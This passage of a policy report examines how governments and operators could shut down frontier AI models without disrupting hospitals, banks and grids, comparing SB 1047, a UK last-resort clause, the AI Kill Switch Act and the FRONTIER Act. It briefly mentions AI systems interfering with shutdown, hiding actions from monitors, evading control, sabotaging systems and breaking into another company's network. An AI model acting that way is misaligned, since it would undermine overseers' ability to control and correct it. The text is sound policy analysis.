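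Public procurement is probably the quickest way to start separating systems. A health ministry could require its hosting companies to keep its records out of buildings with frontier AI, or at least to run the servers that hold them on separate breakers, generators and cooling. It should also require the companies to give notice before they change what runs in the building. A large buyer can get terms that a small clinic can't, and a company that has adapted a building for a ministry can sell space in it to others.

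However, procurement affects only what the ministry buys. A clinic's records may depend on a chain of software firms, none of which has promised anything about which buildings it uses. Regulators could require hospitals and banks to find out where their essential systems run and to move the most important ones. That would cover private organizations too, but the cloud companies' customers would bear the cost, and it would work only if the cloud companies disclosed enough about their buildings.

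Permits put more of the cost on the company installing the AI chips. A local authority could allow a large AI cluster only in a building without critical tenants, or require hall-level breakers and separate backup power before the chips arrive. This is cheap for a new building because the electrical plans can still be changed. The permit would also have to cover changes of use, since a rule for new AI sites would miss a conversion like Prometheus. A town competing for investment may hesitate to set conditions that the next town doesn't, so a state or national rule would be more reliable.

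Only a few companies would need to agree for any of this to have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All but Meta also run large general-purpose clouds. These companies could adopt a common rule for new buildings, but they may need advice on antitrust law because they would be competitors agreeing to restrict where they offer a product.

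The rule should apply only to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, generate images or run smaller models. Forcing all AI out of ordinary data centers would cost far more than moving frontier AI alone, and the hospital's own scan-analysis software would have to move too.

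### What looks realistic for each workload

Realistic separation is stricter for training than for inference, and stricter for new buildings than for old ones.

| Workload | Realistic separation from critical services | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Separate buildings now, and separate sites for the largest clusters | Older mixed campuses and shared control planes |
| Inference on large AI campuses | Separate buildings or sites | Keeping critical services from moving in later |
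| Frontier models sold through general cloud regions | Separate halls with their own breakers at first, then separate buildings as regions grow | Scarce chips and customers who want the models in every region |
| Smaller AI models and other non-frontier AI | No special separation | Deciding which models count as frontier AI |
| The most urgent services, such as emergency calls | Buildings without frontier AI, plus a control plane that doesn't depend on the AI's | The cost of running a second set of software and staff |

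Giving every hospital and bank a completely separate control plane looks unrealistic. Each one would need its own engineers at all hours, and a small system with inexperienced staff might fail more often than the large cloud it replaced. For most critical services, the money would be better spent on a separate building and a tested way to keep working without the cloud's management software.

The cheapest time to move a tenant out of an existing mixed building is when the tenant's servers are due for replacement. Companies typically replace ordinary servers every five or six years. A host could install a hospital's next servers in a building without frontier AI and copy the records across while the old machines were still running. Waiting until then would save most of the cost of an early move, but in the meantime the hospital would depend on the breakers in its present building.

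## Critical services that depend on the AI model itself

If a hospital's software sends requests to a frontier model over the internet, shutting down that model can stop part of the hospital's work, even if the hospital keeps its records in a building with no AI in it. Separate breakers, generators and control planes protect the hospital's own computers, but they don't help software that needs the model's responses.

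Sharing infrastructure with an AI model and depending on that model are separate risks. A payment processor that uses no AI goes down if operators cut power to the building it shares with an AI cluster, but it keeps running if the developer withdraws the model through software. A clinic with servers in its own basement can still use its records when a distant data center loses power, but if it uses the model to sort patients' messages, it loses that help however carefully someone stops the model. More precise switches can't prevent this loss, because they would still shut down the model the clinic needs.

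### From the model to the hospital

Hospitals often get AI through software they already use, and several companies can be involved in supplying it. In April 2023, Microsoft and Epic announced that they would add OpenAI's models to Epic's software, which holds the records of many large US hospitals. One of the first uses was drafting replies to patients' messages. OpenAI trains the model, Microsoft runs it, Epic connects it to the records, and a doctor or nurse checks each draft. If OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew the model, the records would stay available, but staff would have to write the replies themselves. The hospital may have no contract with OpenAI, and its managers may not know which version of the model they are using.

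Some medical AI may not rely on a frontier model. *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026) describes Abridge's software, which began by drafting notes from conversations between doctors and patients and now also covers nursing work and insurance claims. The software uses custom Nvidia models, so an order to shut down a frontier model might not affect it. A hospital would have to ask Abridge to find out.

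Evidence that critical services use AI is much easier to find than evidence that they depend on it. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey had adopted AI. But a doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter would lose only a few minutes without it. A hospital depends on a model when its staff could no longer do the work in time without it. Dependence becomes more likely if the hospital stops employing the people who used to do the work, or if new staff never learn to do it.

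### When several models fail at once

Ordinary outages give some idea of what would happen if a model were withdrawn. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems at about the same time. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

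Neither report names a hospital, bank or utility that had to stop work. Perhaps few of them depended on these models, or their backups worked, or nobody told a reporter. An interruption of a few hours is also a mild test compared with the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted more than 18 days.

The September outages are more informative about backup models. SpaceXAI said that its computing center in Memphis had failed and apologized to its "compute partners". Anthropic, which rents SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 campus in Memphis, blamed its own outage that morning on an infrastructure problem. The companies identified no common cause, as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out, though the overlap is suggestive. Whatever the cause, a hospital that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup could find that both depended on SpaceXAI's facilities in Memphis.

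A second model from the same developer is an even weaker backup, because both can fail at once. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an outage tracker's page, quotes Anthropic's status notices about errors in five named Claude models and others. The errors lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes. Switching to another Claude model worked in June because the government's order covered only two of them, but it wouldn't work if Anthropic's whole service went down or a cloud company suspended its account.

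### How a service can prepare

The first step is to list every task that uses a model. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* recommends that financial firms record where their AI systems run, what data and tools they can use, and which business processes they can affect. A hospital's list should also name the model behind each product and the company that hosts it. The vendor may be the only party that knows this, and it may change models later, so the contract should require it to give notice when it does.

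Next, the hospital can sort the tasks by how soon harm would begin if the model stopped. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal briefing on the website of the British industry group NEPIC, gives the example of an accounting firm whose AI agent signs up new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. The tiers below apply the same idea to critical services, using hypothetical examples.

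| Harm begins within | Example of a task | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Switching equipment on a power grid | Ordinary control software takes over automatically, with a trained operator on shift |
| Hours | Checking payments for fraud | A second model that the bank has already tested, or simpler rules |
| Days | Sorting patients' messages | More staff and a quick way to find the urgent messages |
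| Weeks | Writing up routine appointments | Staff write their own notes |

A substitute model suits the middle tiers best. It should come from another developer and run in different buildings, and it needs to be tested on the actual task because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. NEPIC also suggests considering older models, which often do the job well enough and are less likely to be the target of a shutdown. The hospital or its vendor may need to reserve computing capacity too, because if a popular model becomes unavailable, thousands of customers will turn to the same few substitutes within hours, much as displaced AWS customers overwhelmed the healthy zones in the UAE.

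If no substitute is available, people have to do the work. Suppose a hospital group receives 600 patient messages a day, and its nurses can answer 650 with the model's help but only 350 without it. After three days without the model, 750 messages are waiting. When the model returns, the nurses can clear only 50 of the backlog each day, so catching up takes another 15 days. But if 100 of each day's messages are urgent, the nurses can answer all of those without the model, as long as they can identify them. A simple way to sort messages without AI, such as a box patients tick if their message is urgent, might therefore prevent most of the harm.

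Compensation is unlikely to make up for a failure to prepare for a shutdown. Under Anthropic's standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and isn't liable for the customer's losses. NEPIC adds that hosting the model in Britain wouldn't prevent a foreign developer from switching it off remotely.

The developer can reduce the harm by withdrawing the model in stages. If it judges that six hours is a safe timeframe, it might cut off autonomous agents and new users immediately, ordinary customers within an hour, and critical services last. Each critical service would get a warning at the start and could confirm when it had switched to its fallback. If the danger is too urgent for a staged withdrawal, even ten minutes' warning would let a grid operator take back control of its equipment.

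Staging also requires the developer to recognize critical users, which is hard if a vendor sends every customer's requests through one key. The developer then can't tell a hospital's requests from a hair salon's. Vendors could fix this with little effort by using a separate key for critical customers, but they have to do it before the emergency.

Finally, the hospital has to practice shutting the model off. In a useful drill, managers would turn it off for a full day and night, count the delayed tasks and see whether staff could find the instructions for working without it. If the hospital can't risk this even on a quiet day, it probably depends on the model too much. Managers should also practice turning the model back on, since staff will have to enter a day's handwritten work into the system.

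### Texas, February 2021

The people making cuts can spare critical users only if they know who those users are. In February 2021, Texas utilities had lists of customers to spare from power cuts, such as hospitals and police stations, but the lists left out much of the industry that supplied fuel to power stations.

Early on 15 February 2021, power stations in Texas were failing in extreme cold, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. At one point its operators had nine minutes to stop about another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The ordered cuts reached 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, from the cuts or damage to power lines. At least 210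 people died, most from causes connected to the outages.

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. Most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists. Some therefore lost power in the ordered cuts, which reduced the supply of gas to the power stations and made the electricity shortage worse.

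The incomplete lists made the emergency worse, but it's unclear by how much. Loss of power caused 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production, but that figure includes outages from power lines brought down by the storm, which the investigators couldn't separate from the ordered cuts. The lists didn't cause the emergency, since freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58 percent of the fall, and 60 percent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had them before the ordered cuts began.

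The gap arose because gas companies had to apply for critical status, and the state's form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. ERCOT decided how much power to cut but let the utilities choose which customers lost it, and it didn't anticipate that the cuts would reach gas facilities. Investigators of a similar freeze in 2011 had already identified ordered power cuts as one of the main causes of lost gas production. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), FERC's preliminary report, recommended requiring grid operators to identify critical gas facilities and protect them from such cuts.

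A register of critical AI users could easily have the same gap. A hospital would probably remember to register, but the small firm whose software assigns its ambulances might not, and neither might the company that supplies that firm with maps. If the developer kept serving the hospital but cut off the map company, the ambulances could go to the wrong place. Whoever keeps the register therefore has to trace each critical service through its suppliers, as a hospital does in its own inventory.

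A register can also be too long. ERCOT's utilities had to spare critical customers and keep at least a quarter of demand in reserve for automatic emergency cuts. That left too few other customers to rotate the outages among, and some people went without power for as long as four days. If every software company with one hospital among its customers counted as critical, a staged withdrawal of an AI model would leave much of its use untouched until the last stage.

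Texas Senate Bill 3, signed in June 2021, requires officials to map the electricity supply chain and update the map yearly. It also calls for at least one power-cut drill each summer and each winter. Under the law, a gas facility can get critical status only if it is prepared to operate in a weather emergency. An AI register could set a similar condition by giving a hospital a later place in the withdrawal order only if it has a tested fallback.

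### What existing rules require

The original bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The original bill also called for a tested fallback and for operators to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause about disruption from a shutdown.

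The law that passed in 2025 requires much less. If an AI system controls critical infrastructure, even partly, its operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025)). The operator can write the policy after the system is running. The law doesn't require the policy to include a fallback, though a careful operator might include one.

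Even that duty may not cover many uses of frontier models. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) excludes systems that give information or recommendations in ordinary language, if a usage policy bars them from generating unlawful content. The law would probably not cover a utility whose engineers ask a chatbot how to reroute power. But the act also supports narrow shutdowns by requiring state and local restrictions on lawful computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". Montana officials who cut off a whole building when they could have cut off one hall might struggle to meet that standard.

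Financial regulators have gone further, though their rules cover technology suppliers in general. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and mark those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, firms must have plans for leaving a supplier and moving the work elsewhere. They must also test their continuity plans at least once a year. A frontier model that a bank uses over the internet would probably count as a technology service under these rules.

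An exit plan may be too slow for an emergency. Under DORA, a contract for a critical function should include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away from it. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening the government's letter arrived. A bank that had planned for a six-month move would have met part of the rules but would also have needed a fallback that evening.

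DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the technology companies that matter most to finance. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was developing AI models. Supervisors could therefore examine a cloud company that hosts a model, but would not have the same direct power over an independent developer that can withdraw the model.

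Britain has a similar system. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to regulators.

Separate British rules require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. This is a good test for AI because it applies whatever causes the disruption. If a bank sets a two-hour limit on stopped payments, but its staff need six hours to replace the model that checks payments, the bank already fails the test, even if no one has ordered a shutdown. NEPIC argues that the June suspension made the loss of a model a foreseeable risk,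 so organizations subject to resilience rules should plan for it or face possible penalties.

### Should critical services lose the model last?

A serious objection to sparing critical users is that a dangerous model could do the most harm in a power grid or a hospital. Cutting off hobbyists while leaving the model connected there would leave the greatest risk in place.

Whether the objection holds depends on the danger. In June, officials worried that foreign users would misuse the models. A hospital whose staff the developer can identify is an unlikely source of such misuse, so letting it keep the model would add little risk. The government accepted similar reasoning when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations before other users.

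If the worry is that the model is sabotaging systems or deceiving its users, the objection is right, and critical services should lose access first, especially where the model can operate equipment or change records. The register is still useful because the developer can use it to decide whom to warn and help first. It should therefore record how each service uses the model without fixing the order of withdrawal, which should depend on the emergency.

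A partial shutdown may sometimes be enough. The developer or the hospital could block the model from using tools and cancel its pending tasks, but let staff keep asking it questions. The model then couldn't change a prescription directly, but it could still give doctors bad advice, so this is a poor option if the model may be trying to cause harm.

A good fallback makes it easier to justify cutting a hospital off from the AI model, so the hospital has much less need for an exemption. Suppose that cutting off a hospital without a fallback does 10 units of harm, and that leaving it connected would do 200 if the alarm is right. Cutting it off is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 5 percent chance of being right. If a fallback reduces the harm of cutting it off to 1 unit, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent.

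Exemptions also make the exempted customers targets for theft. If hospitals are the last customers with access to a powerful hacking model, criminals will want to steal a hospital's access key. An exemption should therefore expire after a few hours unless the developer renews it, and it should cover only the tasks on the hospital's inventory that can't yet run without the model.

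## Laws and bills that require shutdown capability in advance

In an emergency, officials can shut down AI without also shutting down a hospital's systems only if someone has already installed a switch that allows it. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law requiring the developers or hosts of frontier AI to have one. The main attempts are California's vetoed SB 1047, a British proposal known as new clause 12, and the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Another US bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government order a shutdown but doesn't explicitly require companies to be ready for one.

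The European Union's AI Act is the nearest equivalent among laws already passed. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run a power grid, to have a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. It also allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, and to fine a provider that refuses. Neither rule covers the data centers where the models run.

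### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy of the model or its derivatives under the developer's control. The duty didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

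The developer decided when to use this ability and had to describe the conditions in a written safety plan. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. The bill defined only a full shutdown, so a developer that could turn everything off but couldn't suspend one customer would have complied.

The bill separately required companies that ran large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A single customer is a sensible unit to shut down in a building with several tenants. But the bill didn't require the operator to keep other customers online. A host with one breaker for the whole building might have argued that it complied, since cutting everyone's power also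 cuts that customer's.

The clause on critical infrastructure had a similar gap. It required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This would have covered a hospital whose software relied on the model, but the developer would not have had to give a warning or wait for a fallback. Cluster operators had no such duty, although their switches could cut off a hospital whose systems run in the next data hall.

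Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to build a shutdown capability.

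### New clause 12 in Britain

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the security rules for essential services and their technology suppliers. The bill would also regulate data centers, and Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a power to shut them down. His proposal had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents.

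*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that the data center "used or deployed". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network or information system, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk included large-scale disruption to essential services, which a poorly targeted shutdown could also cause.

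Clause 12 would have required more preparation than any of the other texts. Operators of data centers used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular exercises. An exercise can reveal that a breaker also powers cooling for neighboring equipment, or that nobody on the night shift knows which racks hold the model. But the clause left the details to later regulations, which an operator might have been able to satisfy by rehearsing only the shutdown of the whole building.

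The operator had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before the data center could resume operations. The clause didn't exempt other tenants' computers that had nothing to do with the AI, so if a minister shut down a whole building, a hospital's servers might have had to stay off while engineers investigated someone else's model.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centers "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation" (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). He argued that having them in Britain lets the government regulate them. He also noted that most are in Greater London, so losing even a few shared data centers could affect customers across the country.

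The Commons finished with the bill the same day, according to the stage dates in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Clause 12 was not added to the bill, and three members of the House of Lords (Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding) proposed a revised version of the clause.

Their clause, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale. That was an improvement, because a developer can usually stop one model more precisely than the data centre operator hosting it can. Companies that failed to meet the duties could have faced penalties that included up to two years in prison.

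The revision also created a gap for unreleased models. An emergency could now involve any AI system operating from a data center, released or not, but the power to stop a single system still covered only those available to many people in Britain or to essential services. For an unreleased model, the only power available was to shut down the data center. A minister could argue that this includes the power to shut down part of a data center, but it would be safer to write that into the law.

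### The government's reply

From the start, ministers had resisted singling out AI. In February, a minister asked an MP to withdraw amendments on reporting incidents involving AI, because the bill was "technology-agnostic" and the government preferred to deal with AI risks mainly at the point of use (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*).

Supporters of the Lords clause called the power a "vital safety net", as quoted in Fadilpašić's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026). The government rejected it in September. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if someone developed a similar one abroad.

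The argument is strong if people in Britain are using a model that runs in Virginia. It is weaker if the model runs in a British data center, because turning it off there stops the copies running there, even if the people they harm are in other countries. The argument would also be poor coming from the US government, since many leading developers and much of their computing are in the United States.

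Other critics thought the switch would leave Britain too dependent on foreign suppliers. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a call for British firms to also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. In June the Commons had voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a government strategy on that subject, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

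The Lords examined the bill in Grand Committee, where a single objection can block an amendment. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* shows that the committee had moved past the clause's place in the bill by 4 September.

In October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help establish how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, calls it a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and punish those that don't comply. Smith also objected that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving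 Parliament almost no time to examine it.

These accounts describe powers to investigate AI companies, which might help officials decide when to shut down an AI system but wouldn't create the capability to do it. The bill still wasn't law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Given the government's opposition, the final act is unlikely to contain a last-resort shutdown power.

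One of its ordinary duties could still make shutdowns more precise. Data center operators would have to report a serious incident in full within 72 hours, then identify the customers it probably harmed and keep them informed. An operator that can list those customers after an incident could also make such a list beforehand, and use it to see who would lose service if each breaker were opened.

### The British bill's existing direction powers

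Even without clause 12, clause 43 of the bill would let ministers give orders on national security grounds. It covers risks involving the network and information systems of regulated organizations, which would include large data centers. A minister might be able to use this power to make a data center stop an AI system, but the operator wouldn't have had to install a suitable switch or practice using it.

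In August the government proposed a second power, to issue "vendor-related directions" when an organization's use of a vendor's goods or services creates a risk to national security. Ministers could order the organization to disable a product or stop using it, even if the vendor is abroad. They could, for example, order an electricity company to stop using a particular foreign AI model in its control room, which would leave the model available to everyone else.

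This draft protects against excessive orders much better than clause 12 did. The Secretary of State must consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate to its purpose. The direction must name the organization, the vendor and the product, and allow a reasonable time for any action it requires. Ministers must also give reasons and, where practicable, consult both companies, with exceptions for national security.

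These powers would be a poor way to stop a model that was attacking many organizations at once, because ordering one electricity company to stop using the model doesn't stop the copies used by other customers or by the developer.

Lord Clement-Jones also proposed letting the government's AI Security Institute suspend a frontier system that failed its safety standards and posed a material risk to essential services. When using this power, the institute would have had to "have regard to the desirability of" proportionate regulation, which is a weaker duty than having to make each suspension proportionate.

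### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop at current prices. It would regulate companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to restrict the system at several levels, by suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use; cutting off users' access; stopping inference; or shutting the system down completely. A company that failed to maintain these abilities could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

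This is the best list of shutdown levels in any of the texts. A company that could only shut everything down at once would be breaking the law even before an emergency. The duty to be able to suspend a pattern of use is especially valuable because companies would need to have something like Anthropic's new classifier ready in advance.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, escaping control, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Officials would then check that the company had complied.

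The bill has some large gaps, though. It wouldn't let the government stop training, and it's unclear whether it applies to models that a company uses only internally. It also wouldn't cover a developer that hadn't yet sold anything, however capable its model was.

The Kill Switch Act also relies on the developer to obey, and its fine of $20 million a day for refusing might not persuade a large developer. Anthropic could be paying about $41 million a day for its contract with SpaceXAI alone. If the developer has lost control of its systems, no fine will help, and the shutdown has to go through the host. SB 1047's duty on cluster operators would have been useful in that case, but the Kill Switch Act has no equivalent.

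### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's deployment, its use inside the company, or its development, including training. The Secretary could act before any harm happened, but would have to find that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage.

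The incident would also have to involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, committing an attack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This list makes the trigger more precise, but it could exclude other disasters, such as a model damaging a power grid by mistake while its operators are watching.

Each order would have to name the developer and the models, explain the danger, and state how the developer could fix it and what would end the order. It would also bind anyone who takes part in the suspended activity, which could include a cloud company. By default, it would cover modified versions of the named models and any models trained on them. That makes evasion harder, but a successful model can have many derivatives, including small ones that pose none of the danger.

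A provisional order would need only a preliminary basis and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need the full finding and could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift the order if the risk ended. None of the other texts has such clear rules for ending a shutdown.

The bill doesn't explicitly require developers to build or test a shutdown switch in advance. Its penalties do give them a reason to make sure they can comply. A developer could face fines of $10 million a day for each violation, and people who willfully break an order could face up to 10 years in prison. But a company that could obey only by cutting off all its models might do so to avoid the penalties, even if the order covered only one of them.

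### How the texts compare

The British column uses the Lords version of the clause.

| | SB 1047 | British last-resort clause | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, or a court by injunction | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own plan | AI-related compromise posing a catastrophic risk | A covered incident has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk |
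| Smallest stop it names | One customer's computing | One widely deployed AI system | One account, user or pattern of use | One model, or a restriction on it |
| Largest stop | All training and copies the developer controls | A whole data center | A company's frontier AI systems | Training, internal use and deployment of the named models and their derivatives |
| Preparation | Shutdown ability before training starts | Equipment, secure channels and exercises | Ability to stop at each level | None explicitly required |
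| Protection for others | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure | None specific | Selective stops must be possible | Order must name the models |
| Time limit | None | None | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Review | Ordinary courts | Report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court after forced action | Appeal to the Secretary | Administrative hearing, then courts after a final order |
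| Compensation | None specified | High Court can award it after forced action | None specified | None specified |

### Does any text require the narrowest effective stop?

None of the four requires officials to choose the narrowest measure that would work. The Kill Switch Act comes closest in practice because the narrow options would exist, but the Secretary could still order a complete shutdown when suspending one account would be enough. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model without suspending it, but also leaves the choice to the Secretary. The British clause covered both individual AI systems and entire data centers, with no rule about which to try first.

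The clearest limits appear in texts written for other purposes. Montana's narrow-tailoring rule, for example, binds only state and local authorities. Britain's proposed vendor-related directions would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the minister would decide whether they are, and the draft doesn't mention harm to outsiders such as other tenants.

General law would fill part of the gap. When an order interferes with someone's rights, including property rights, British courts can ask whether a less intrusive measure was available. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to nuclear proliferation. The Supreme Court struck the order down as arbitrary and disproportionate because it singled out one bank for a problem that other Iranian banks shared. But the ruling came in 2013, almost four years after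 the order, and a hospital cut off from its records can't wait that long for a remedy.

A short, explicit rule could require officials to name in the order the smallest unit they reasonably believe they can shut down to stop the danger in time, list the critical services this is likely to disrupt, and explain why a smaller shutdown wouldn't work. If the first shutdown failed, they could move to a larger one immediately.

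The words "reasonably believe" and "in time" should prevent most of the delay that could arise if officials hesitated, or if a company's lawyers argued about breakers while the model did more damage. Officials could shut down the whole building without first trying the hall switch if that switch was unreliable and there was no time for a second try.

Such a rule would do little by itself, because if a building had only one switch, an order to cut off the whole building would still comply. The rule has to come with a duty to install switches that cut off smaller parts of the building. The British clause could have created that duty by requiring equipment that can stop an AI system separately from the rest of the building, and exercises that prove the equipment works.

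### Are the triggers too vague?

A trigger can be too loose or too strict, and the events of 2026 suggest how these triggers would work in practice. In June, Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or major damage. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have allowed the government to act. The FRONTIER Act might have, but only if the Secretary thought a disaster on the required scale was imminent, which would have been hard to show when experts disagreed about whether the model was unusually dangerous.

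The Kill Switch Act might have covered OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, since an AI system breaking into another company's network on its own seems like a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act lists cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, but it would also have required the harm to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

The Kill Switch Act's loosest trigger is probably concealment. Developers have seen models hide things from monitors in tests, and minor cases will probably occur in ordinary use. Under the bill, one minor case could in principle justify shutting down a model that millions of people use. Supporters can fairly reply that if a model hides its actions, officials should be able to stop it before anyone knows how much harm it has done.

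Both sides have a point because each text uses the same trigger for every level of shutdown. Weaker evidence can justify a smaller cut, so a law could set a different trigger for each level. Signs of concealment might be enough to suspend some accounts or block the model's tools for a day, while cutting power to a shared building would require strong evidence of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act requires less evidence for a 45-day order than for a longer one, but it doesn't vary the evidence required with the size of the cut.

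### Safeguards against misuse and mistakes

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticized it or to favor a competitor. It could also be wrong. The June order took effect within hours even though its legal basis and the danger were both disputed.

A dedicated law might reduce this risk by replacing improvised orders with orders that have known limits. The FRONTIER Act tries this by making its own procedure the only way to suspend a frontier developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. This would conflict with the Kill Switch Act as written, although a small amendment could reconcile the two. The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't stop officials from citing a different reason, such as foreign access to the models, and using export controls as they did in June.

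Review is weak in both US bills. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary would have five days to decide, so a successful appeal could end a mistaken shutdown in about a week. But the Secretary who gave the order would also hear the appeal, and the model would stay off in the meantime. The bill sets no date for the order to end if the appeal fails.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could block a provisional order until the final order was issued. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer who ran it. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a similar order could end before a judge could stop it.

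A shutdown order should take effect immediately, because a court might otherwise freeze it while the model was causing harm, but that risk doesn't justify keeping courts away for six weeks. A better compromise would be for each order to expire after a few days unless a judge who had seen the evidence, in secret if necessary, agreed to extend it. The judge could also ask whether a smaller shutdown would now be enough, since officials usually know more after a few days than in the first hour.

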